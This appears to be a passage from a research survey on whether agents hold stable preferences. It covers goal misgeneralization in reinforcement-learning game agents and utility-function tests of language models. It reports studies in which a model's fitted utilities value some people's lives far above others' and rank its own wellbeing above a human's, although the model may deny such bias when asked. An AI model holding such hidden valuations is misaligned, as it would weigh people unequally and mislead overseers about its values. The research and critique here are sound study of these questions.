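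*The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) tested this prediction by having people price bets in repeated auctions. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment depends on someone else's bid, so the best strategy is to bid one's true value. The usual reversals appeared at first. By the fifth repetition, reversals in the usual direction were no more common than reversals in the other direction, which is what stable preferences with random errors would produce. When people priced the bets individually, the results were similar to the auction's in the first round but different by the fifth, so repetition alone was not enough to produce the change seen in the auction.

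The auctions can also be read as evidence that preferences are constructed. A bidder who sees the market price after each round may move towards it without learning anything about his own tastes. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions for listening to their unpleasant noise, with some groups starting from a high anchor and others from a low one. Over the rounds, bids converged within each group but not across groups. If people had been discovering what silence was worth to them, the effect of the anchor should have faded. Anchoring was weak in the later replications, so this result should itself be replicated.

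The third reading, stable preferences with errors, best explains the results in which people seemed least consistent. Most of Tversky's loops look unremarkable once we allow for changing rankings and only 20 repetitions, and noise can explain much of the low correlation between lottery tasks. This reading is much weaker at explaining the disease problem and the original reversals, where the majority switched in the direction the experimenters had predicted.

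Different preferences may also fit different readings. Someone who has bought coffee every morning for twenty years has had time to learn how he likes it, and no wording of the question will make him prefer it cold. He has probably never priced a 33 per cent chance of $16, so he may have to invent an answer on the spot. His general caution may still persist for decades and make his price lower than his neighbour's, but predicting the price itself would also require knowing how he was asked.

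## Do reinforcement-learning policies keep the same goal in new environments?

Researchers can test the preferences of a neural network that plays video games more easily than those of a human subject, because they can put the network into thousands of situations they design. They also know exactly which reward they trained it on, but that reward doesn't determine which goal, if any, the network will pursue in new environments.

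In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points by reaching a coin. Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to more reward more likely. If the coin is always at the far right, a network that heads for the coin and one that just runs right earn the same points on every level, so the rewards provide no basis for selecting one over the other, however long training lasts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. The network learns one goal or the other depending on which its architecture and training program make easier to learn, and partly on chance.

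### Capable but off target

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The networks still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization: an agent remains capable in a new environment but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. A network that fell into the first pit would also earn little reward, but that would be a failure of capability.

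To make "as if it were pursuing a goal" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is higher than p_device on average over its paths there. p_agent is the probability of a path τ if an agent pursuing some goal produced it, and p_device is the probability if a device did, where a device is a fixed rule for reacting to observations. Each is an average over the possible goals or devices, weighted by η, the probability that each goal or device has before anyone sees the path. For an agent with goal R, the probability of taking the path is p(τ | R).

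Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a small grid, using paths they had scripted. One scripted policy always walked to the square where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability that it was an agent. Another moved at random until it came across the single route it had memorised, and its probability was about 7 per cent. The possible goals were all of the form "reach this square", which excludes the trivial goal of doing whatever the policy does. In larger environments, it is hard to choose such a list, and the calculation soon becomes infeasible. For the video games, they simply proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour they saw.

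They found similar behaviour in three other games:

- Networks trained in mazes with cheese in the top-right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- A network trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials.
- In "keys and chests", opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. Networks trained with twice as many chests as keys went on to collect every key when keys outnumbered chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes they got stuck trying to collect the keys displayed in their own inventory.

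When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the networks missed it much less often in new levels. In those training levels, running right and reaching the coin earned different rewards. Even networks trained without those levels missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

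### One goal or several tendencies

One way to describe these results is that the network has a stable but unintended preference for being at the right-hand end rather than at the coin, wherever the two are. Another is that it has learned several tendencies, such as approaching coins and running right, and different observations trigger each one. In training, these tendencies all led to the same place, so nobody could tell them apart.

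CoinRun gives a reason to be careful with the first description. The network has two outputs, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. A researcher who inferred the network's preferences from these estimates would have expected the agent to stay at the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

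*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal workings of one of the maze networks, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of 5,239 new mazes in which the cheese lay outside that area and the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separated at a fork. A statistical model predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, using the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the distance from the cheese to the corner.

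Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that which one it pursues depends on the context. But much of this pattern would also fit a single fixed preference. If the cheese is worth 10 points, the corner is worth 8 and each step subtracts 0.5, an agent should choose the cheese whenever it is less than four steps farther away than the corner. The agent's choice would then vary between mazes even though its values stayed the same.

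The network seemed to respond to the straight-line distance to the cheese as well as the number of steps, which is better evidence for triggered tendencies. An agent that weighed outcomes against effort would count only the steps, and cheese just behind a wall may be thirty steps away. But the effect was small. The model's predictions were still 81.7 per cent accurate without straight-line distance, and in several networks trained with other cheese regions that distance made no difference.

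Mini and colleagues examined a layer of the network containing 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 grids called channels. In eleven channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising a single number often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there.

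They could also influence the two goals separately. Subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the layer's activations reduced cheese-seeking, while adding a similar "top-right" difference drew the network towards the corner, and both changes worked when applied together. This suggests that the network pursues the cheese and the corner through partly separate mechanisms, which is hard to learn from behaviour alone. The network could still have a single ranking that covers both goals, because an agent can weigh two things that it detects by different means. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, so it may have changed the network's perception rather than its preferences.

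A language model that moves to the wrong square on a grid may have the right goal but misrepresent where it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports decoding a rough map from the internal activity of a model navigating a grid. The map included the model's own position and the goal's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it.

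### Better tests

Researchers could use new mazes to test whether the network has a preference between cheese and corner or only a tendency triggered by the sight of cheese, changing one thing at a time. If they add walls that lengthen the route to the cheese but leave its straight-line distance the same, both descriptions may predict less cheese-seeking. If they move the cheese closer in a straight line without shortening the route, only the triggered tendency predicts more. They could also recolour the walls, which should not affect a preference between cheese and corner. If they let the game continue after the network reaches the corner, a network that ranks the corner above the cheese, and the cheese above nothing, should then go and get the cheese.

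Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested for an ordering more directly. They trained 108 networks to reach coloured shapes in mazes, 12 of them on a single object and 96 on one object and then another. They then tested each network in mazes with two objects, running 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Nothing in training had required a consistent ranking of these objects. Yet when they fitted one score per object to three-quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence of an approximate ordering over objects, but it doesn't show that the ordering would hold in other environments, since all the mazes were of one kind.

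Brown and Young also predict these rankings from the training history. In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the goal object's features until they add up to a fixed total. Some features gain value faster than others. Suppose the total is 1, all values start at zero, and shapes gain value four times as fast as colours. Training on a red cross then gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" a value of 0.2, so the network will pursue a black cross (0.8) more than a red ring (0.2).

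If the second goal is a black ring, the red cross keeps its value of 1 because the two share no feature. If the second goal is a black cross, its shape already gives it a value of 0.8. Training adds only the missing 0.2, of which "black" gets 0.04, instead of the 0.2 it would have got in a new network. The experiments showed both effects. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, and features that already had value held back the learning of new ones. Brown and Young fitted the full model, which also lets training on one feature affect others, only to networks trained in one stage. It then predicted the choices of networks trained in two.

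### The same training with another seed

Brown and Young trained each network only once. A random seed determines a network's starting weights and, in these games, which levels it trains on, so a run with another seed could produce a different ranking. Langosco and colleagues reported that their results were consistent across several seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 networks in a simpler maze and found much more variation.

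Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed a flaw in the yellow-gem experiment. The program shrinks each picture before passing it to the network, and this made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The network may therefore have chosen the gem partly because the line was often missing from its input. They redrew the objects to correct this and trained 100 networks to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most networks still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line and others the gem.

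One proposed explanation is that the network receives each picture as separate red, green and blue images, and yellow appears in both the red and the green ones. A network that learned to find the yellow line in the red image will later find the yellow gem there but not a green line, while one that learned to use the green image can find both. On a black background, about as many networks preferred a red line to a green one as preferred green to red. The explanation is incomplete, though, because networks trained on a red line, which appears in only one image, also split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

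Among 512 networks trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained ten networks would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting one like it. Another network seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed this cycle to chance because the margins were so small.

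Networks can also pursue the same goal by different methods. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some simulated robots learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, a method that often fails on a real robot. The researchers therefore trained several policies and kept the one that coped best with random disturbances.

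Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to make separate training runs produce policies that act alike. Their method makes a policy's actions more random wherever two estimates of future reward disagree, which keeps runs from settling early on different behavior. On 18 simulated movement tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100 without loss of performance. But Hussing and colleagues measured agreement in situations that the trained policies reach. Two CoinRun networks could agree in all such situations and still act differently once someone moves the coin.

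### Training on the levels that matter

Placing some coins at random helps only if the designer knows which levels to add. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make the training program search for those levels. They compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy gets a return on the true goal more than C below the best possible. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels used after training are C-distinguishing, and all the rest are non-distinguishing.

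Ordinary training maximises average return only approximately. Let returns range from 0 to 1, and let ε be the largest accepted shortfall from the maximum average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy within that limit pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift and falls more than βC short on the true goal. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most 0.01. The theorem shows that the average return may not rule out this policy, but not that training will find it.

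The alternative is to minimise the worst regret. A policy π's regret on level θ is the return it misses there:

G(π, θ) = (best possible return on θ) − (return of π on θ).

An adversary keeps choosing levels where the policy has high regret, and the policy trains on them. If the policy always runs to the corner, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they were originally. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret on every level. If its worst-case regret is within ε of zero, its regret is at most ε on every level, and therefore on any later mixture of levels. This guarantee assumes that the adversary can produce levels that distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

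In the experiments, ordinary training on random levels produced policies that pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished the true goal from a proxy, both in a cheese-in-the-corner maze and in keys and chests. In a third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. All the regret-based methods learned the true goal in the corner maze at 1 per cent. The strongest, which also edits levels and uses the best possible return on each, learned the true goal in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 per cent. With no distinguishing levels, it could succeed only if its edits created some.

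Outside such small games, nobody knows the best possible return, so the program has to estimate it, for instance from the best result so far on the same level. With that estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. When chests are scarce, a network rarely gets a high score by luck, so the best result so far may be far below what is possible. A network that wastes time collecting keys then appears to have little regret, and the program doesn't give it more of the levels that would correct it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) continues work on the problem of estimating regret.

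## Does one utility function fit a language model's choices?

Brown and Young predicted most of a maze network's choices from one score per object. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried the same with language models, using 500 short descriptions of states of the world instead of coloured shapes. In one, the model receives a kayak. In others, it becomes a fry cook at McDonald's, an asteroid devastates the Earth, or Japan grants citizenship to some AIs. They tested 23 models from 2023 and 2024, and for each model they proceeded as follows:

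1. They showed the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. It had to answer with one letter.
2. They asked each question ten times, also swapped the two outcomes, and pooled the answers to find how often the model chose each outcome.
3. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome an average utility and a variance.
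4. They then picked new pairs whose fitted averages were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, asked about those, and fitted the model again. They repeated this several times.
5. Finally, they used the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices on pairs they had left out of the fit.

The fourth step greatly reduces the number of questions. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so asking about every pair ten times in both orders would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Most of those answers would add little information, since researchers can tell roughly where outcomes like the kayak and the asteroid belong without comparing them directly.

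### Coherence and capability

The fitted utilities predicted the left-out choices more accurately for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

They also sampled triples of outcomes and estimated how often a model's answers would form a loop. In the largest models the probability was below 1 per cent. The three answers about a triple can combine in eight ways, two of which are loops, so a model that answered at random would form a loop 25 per cent of the time.

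The loop rate partly reflects how strongly the model prefers one outcome to another. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 99 per cent of the time each, its answers form a loop just under 1 per cent of the time. If it is indifferent between three other outcomes and picks at random, the rate for those three is 25 per cent, even though indifference is transitive. A low rate therefore shows that the model is decisive as well as transitive.

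Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more confidently and more consistently across versions of the same question, and they treat this decisiveness as a sign of completeness. But an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between many options, and forcing a choice hides any cases where the agent can't compare the options.

Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity while it processed that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that the network doesn't work out its ranking from scratch for each pair. The ranking may still reflect people's preferences rather than the network's own, because a network trained on human writing would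 probably represent how desirable people find a kayak even if it had no preferences.

### Lotteries and delays

An agent can rank sure outcomes consistently and still choose between gambles without any pattern. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing, and estimated a utility for each from the model's choices. They compared each estimate with the average utility of the lottery's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has utility 2 and nothing has utility −1, this lottery should have utility 0.5. The average gap between the two figures was smaller in more capable models.

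They found the same trend when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, the utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be an average over the candidates who might win. Across models, the error tended to fall as MMLU scores rose (correlation −0.68).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't require this match, because the fitted utilities measure how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, not which gambles it would accept. The shrinking error is informative because utilities measured in these two ways could have differed, but a remaining error doesn't show that a model violates an axiom.

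A related test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible end states. Suppose one start has a 70 per cent chance of leading to the good ending and the other has a 20 per cent chance. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, an agent that cares only about endings should value the starts at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made a promotion less likely after hard work.

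GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, also chose between $1,000 now and various sums one to sixty months later. A hyperbolic discount curve fitted its choices closely, but an exponential one fitted poorly. The saver who planned to wait for 110 euros and then took 100 had a hyperbolic curve too. If GPT-4o applied the same curve again at each later date, some of its rankings of delayed sums would reverse as the dates approached. One utility function can therefore fit all the answers a model gives today even if the model's plans would change over time.

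### Ten lives for one

The most widely quoted results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities N of a good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

N units of X are worth as much as M units of Y when a_X ln(N) + b_X = a_Y ln(M) + b_Y. By this calculation, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. The fit also gave a higher value to GPT-4o's own wellbeing than to a middle-class American's. GPT-4o may reply, when asked directly, that it doesn't favour one country's people over another's.

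These ratios can look more extreme than the choices behind them. If both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b_X − b_Y)/a). Suppose X's curve lies 1.15 above Y's and all variances are 1. The model then chooses X over an equal number of Y about four times in five. The exchange rate is about 3 units of Y for one of X if the slope is 1, 10 if it is 0.5, and 100 if it is 0.25. A model that responds weakly to quantity will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it favours X only moderately. To judge a ten-to-one rate, a reader needs to know how strongly the model preferred a hundred lives to ten as well as how strongly it preferred one nationality to another.

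### Different words for the same question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on superficial features of the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors and odd punctuation, rephrased the request, and replaced the option labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long records of programming work. The utilities from different versions of the questions correlated strongly with one another, while randomly generated utilities did not.

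Utilities from two wordings can be highly correlated across 500 outcomes even if many outcomes with similar utilities switch order. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts every outcome's utility by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The utilities from two wordings then have a correlation of 0.96. But if two outcomes truly differ by 0.2, their order will differ between the two wordings about 36 per cent of the time. Predicting close decisions requires knowing how often such reversals occur, and a correlation across widely varying outcomes provides little information about that.

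### Does a forced answer express a preference?

A person asked to choose between becoming a fry cook and having a new species turn up in the Amazon might find the question absurd and pick A or B only because the instructions required it. The answer might have nothing to do with what that person would do if the choice were real, and the same could be true of a language model's answer.

Forced choices are standard in experimental economics, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that the structure of the answers matters most. If the model merely named a letter to satisfy the instructions, no utility function should predict its answers to questions left out of the fit. This argument counters the suggestion that the answers are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they reflect what the model would pursue. A model that answered every question by estimating what a typical person would choose would also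 give transitive, predictable answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as capability increases, and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. This finding is consistent both with models choosing what they would pursue and with models estimating what a typical person would choose.

The reasoning some models write before they answer shows that an answer can be only loosely connected to a preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, about whether it would rather receive $20 or $30. The model wrote that an AI has no personal preferences and can't receive money, went back and forth, and settled on "Indifferent", which was an allowed answer. It then answered "B", the $30. A researcher who recorded only the final answer would count it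 as an ordinary preference for more money.

### Always picking A

When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often chose whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, tended to choose B. If a model picks A both before and after the two outcomes swap labels, pooling the answers gives each outcome 50 per cent. Critics objected that this makes a bias towards a position look like indifference.

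Mazeika and colleagues reply that always picking A is how some models express indifference when they have to name a letter. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Position therefore decided the answer only when the two options were fairly close in value. Across many models, pooling the two orders also made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better.

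The better predictions don't show that the models were indifferent, because pooling removes a position bias whatever its cause. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the utility of whatever comes first, and values $3,000 at 5.3 and the car at 5. It will pick the first option in both orders although it slightly prefers the money. The comparisons with $1,000 and $10,000 can't distinguish this from indifference, because they change the sum too much. A better test is to raise the $3,000 by a few dollars. If the model was indifferent, it should now choose the money in both orders. If it still picks the first option each time, it has either a position bias that outweighs a small preference or a gap in its preferences.

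### A good fit from a coarse ranking

A utility function can predict a language model's choices with high accuracy even if the model can't rank most outcomes against similar ones, because choices between very unequal outcomes are easy to predict. Suppose a model sorts outcomes into three equally large classes, good, neutral and bad, and has no ranking within a class. Two outcomes picked at random come from different classes two-thirds of the time. A utility function that captured only the classes would predict all of those choices and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 83 per cent. With five equally large classes, the accuracy would be 90 per cent.

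The fit improves with capability, which partly answers this objection. All the models were tested on the same 500 outcomes, so if the outcomes alone guaranteed a good fit, the weaker models would have had one too. But the improvement could come from sorting outcomes into classes more reliably, making finer distinctions within the classes, or both.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same method with 136 to 168 outcomes in each of four domains. It fitted 28 sets of utilities, one for each model and domain, and each set predicted more than 85 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. In three of the domains the outcomes were numbers of people or animals saved, and saving more members of a group should have higher utility. The fitted utilities followed this order almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. The method therefore recovers an obvious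 ordering by quantity, but each set of utilities typically drew on about 9,100 answers, which averages out inconsistencies in single comparisons.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026), by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, used a stricter test. It arranged versions of an option in "ladders" of increasing intensity and checked whether a model's preference moved in the same direction at every step. It also measured how well a version's place on the ladder predicted the model's choices, using a score called AUC. A perfect AUC is 100 per cent, and shuffled ladders gave about 66 per cent. GLM-4.5 Base, a base model, had an AUC of 79.4 per cent, well above the shuffled ladders, but only 10.1 per cent of its results met the step-by-step condition. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning before it answered, had an AUC of 96.1 per cent, and 80.1 per cent of its results met the condition.

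GLM-4.5 Base therefore had a general tendency along the ladders but did not rank neighbouring steps consistently, while Opus 4.6 had a much stronger tendency and ranked neighbouring steps much more consistently. Andrews cites this work when he calls the strength of the coherence finding "contested". The difference between the two models is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that more capable models are more coherent. However, Opus 4.6, unlike GLM-4.5 Base, has had post-training and reasons before answering, so capability may not be the main cause.

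### Shopping with GPT-3.5

Two years earlier, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, the economists Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had tested how GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, allocates a budget. They told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The task had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in all.

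The CCEI is 1 when some utility function explains every purchase. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in each of the four domains. Chen and colleagues also recruited 347 Americans and divided them between the standard tasks and two variations. People who did the same tasks as GPT-3.5 scored lower. GPT-3.5's scores hardly changed when the researchers made its answers more random or told it to act as a woman, a child or an elderly person.

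The model's scores dropped significantly in both variations. One changed how prices were stated, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", but kept the same budgets, so it should not have affected economic reasoning. In the other, the model chose from eleven bundles on the budget line instead of dividing the points freely.

Such a change in wording can make a buyer's choices look irrational even when the buyer follows the same rule throughout. Suppose a buyer always puts 80 points on the good with the larger number next to it and 20 on the other. Chen and colleagues' results don't establish that GPT-3.5 followed this rule, but it shows how the wording might matter. On one budget a point buys 2 units of meat or 1 of tomatoes, and on another these rates are swapped. With the original wording, the larger number marks the cheaper good. The buyer gets 160 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes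 on the first budget, and 20 and 160 on the second. Neither bundle was affordable on the other budget, so the choices are consistent. With the new wording, the first budget lists meat at 0.5 points and tomatoes at 1, so the larger number marks the more expensive good. The buyer now gets 40 units of meat and 80 of tomatoes on the first budget, and 80 and 40 on the second. On each budget the other bundle would have cost only 80 points, so the choices violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.8.

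### Could the model have failed?

A near-perfect CCEI is impressive only if the model could easily have scored worse. Twenty-five budgets with varied prices are usually enough to detect random choice, and Andrews accepts that Chen and colleagues showed their test was powerful enough for their purposes. The lower scores in the two variations also show that GPT-3.5 could do worse. But with only two goods, the test couldn't check transitivity separately.

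The CCEI also could not detect some very simple rules. A model that always spent 50 points on each good would have a CCEI of 1, because this rule maximises a utility function, the square root of the product of the two quantities. The model would get the same score for assets, meat and gifts to strangers while ignoring what the goods were. To rule this out, a researcher has to examine the choices themselves, for example by checking whether the spending shares change sensibly when one good becomes useless.

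Andrews suggests using more goods and more budgets. He also reports Wen's 2025 finding that GARP compliance falls substantially when a prompt assigns the model a specialised role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. Lower compliance means that the model's choices within a role are further from fitting any utility function, which is a different problem from having a separate ranking for each role.

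### Moral questions with prices

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, designed a test that models could fail. He asked 39 models five moral questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings and whether it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose one of 100 sets of five answers, all of which satisfied a constraint that worked like a budget. In some rounds, a higher answer to one question meant a lower answer to another.

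A perfectly consistent model could fail GARP in this design, because its best permitted answer might not be among the 100. Seror therefore compared each model's consistency with that of many artificial data sets, which a program generated by choosing at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5 per cent level if it was more consistent than 95 per cent of these data sets.

| Significance level | Models that passed, out of 39 | Passes expected from random choice |
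|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 7 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 |

More models passed than chance would explain, so at least some of them probably had fairly stable rankings of the answers. But 30 of the 39 did not clearly beat random choice even at the 10 per cent level. This result is much weaker than GPT-3.5's near-perfect CCEI or the low loop rates that Mazeika and colleagues found, although Seror's task was harder, with long lists and unfamiliar trade-offs. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, was one of the seven that passed at the 5 per cent level. That doesn't fit the trend towards more coherence in more capable models, but about two models would be expected to pass by chance, and it may have been one of them.

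Passing is also weak evidence that a model applies moral principles. Seror estimated that the ideal answers of the seven models that passed lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A model that always chose the set of answers nearest the middle would have a valid ranking, and would tend to pass, without weighing honesty against kindness.

### The four axioms

Tak and colleagues tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms separately and allowed "Indifferent" as an answer. In each family of models they tried, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered at once. Tak and colleagues concluded that economic experiments on models without such reasoning are "fundamentally ungrounded", and used only a reasoning model in their later experiments on preferences.

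To test transitivity, the researchers asked the model about every pair in a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death. To test continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, and raised p from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five percentage points. An agent that satisfies the axiom should switch from the certain $20 to the gamble only once. To test independence, they mixed each of two options with the same third option and checked whether the model's choice reversed.

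The continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. To follow it, the model only has to compare expected amounts, and one that switches at exactly 50 per cent has done the arithmetic correctly. Written reasoning helps with arithmetic, so better compliance with these two axioms may reflect better calculation rather than more stable preferences. The transitivity and completeness questions didn't always include a goal, so they provide better evidence about preferences.

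To satisfy completeness, a model had to make the same choice whichever option came first. GPT-4o's answers about the $3,000 and the car, which Mazeika and colleagues count as indifference, would violate this standard. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a third definition, the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on the menu. By that definition, exact completeness is impossible when answers are randomly sampled in the usual way, because every word in the model's vocabulary has at least a tiny probability.

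## Are the remaining inconsistencies random noise?

A language model that answers inconsistently may still have a single ranking. Inconsistencies that come from sampling noise will average out as a researcher collects more answers, but if the same comparisons keep contradicting each other, averaging will not make one ranking fit.

### Seven versions of one outcome

The ladders in *Incoherent Values?* start from outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used, such as a human being happy for ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome. For the happiness example, the worst is a faint flicker of contentment and the best is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before. The researchers then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check 146 ladders, and kept 100. They dropped a ladder if GPT-5.5 failed to put all seven versions in the intended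 order, chose the worse version in more than 5 per cent of direct comparisons, or repeatedly flagged that the steps changed something else as well.

When models chose between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. The harder test compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, asking every question 20 times, ten in each order. Suppose a model would rather have a human be happy than save an alligator, and prefers intense happiness to ordinary happiness. It should then also prefer intense happiness to saving the alligator. So as the versions improve, the share of answers favouring them over the alligator should never fall.

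On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-point curves met this condition, which the researchers call strict monotonicity. GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest score, 10.1 per cent, and Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest, 80.1 per cent. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show one failure, in which GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a post-trained relative of GLM-4.5 Base, chose between human happiness and the life of one alligator. It chose happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

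Many failures may be small. The researchers measured how closely each curve follows the nearest curve that only rises or only falls, and the average fit was 0.932, where 1 is perfect. One of their examples has win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 per cent. It fails the strict test because of the drop from 50 to 48, but its fit is above 0.999.

A flat curve passes the strict test, so a model that always saved the alligator would score 100 per cent without distinguishing any two levels of happiness. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict score of the 16 configurations tested, but the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant trend (58 per cent). Its lead may therefore come partly from choosing the same side at every step.

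### What 20 trials can show

Sampling alone can easily break strict monotonicity. Suppose a model's probability of choosing the ladder's version rises by ten percentage points per step, from 20 to 80 per cent, and a researcher draws 20 independent answers at each step. The number of wins will fall at any given step about one time in five. A model with perfectly stable scores would therefore pass the test, with no fall over all six steps, only about 19 per cent of the time. A model that chose at random would pass about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the probability jumped from 0 to 1, the model would always pass.

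The actual trials were not independent draws, though. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0. At that setting the model always picks the most probable next word, so repeating a question should usually give the same letter. They also report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Sampling noise was therefore probably much weaker than in the calculation above.

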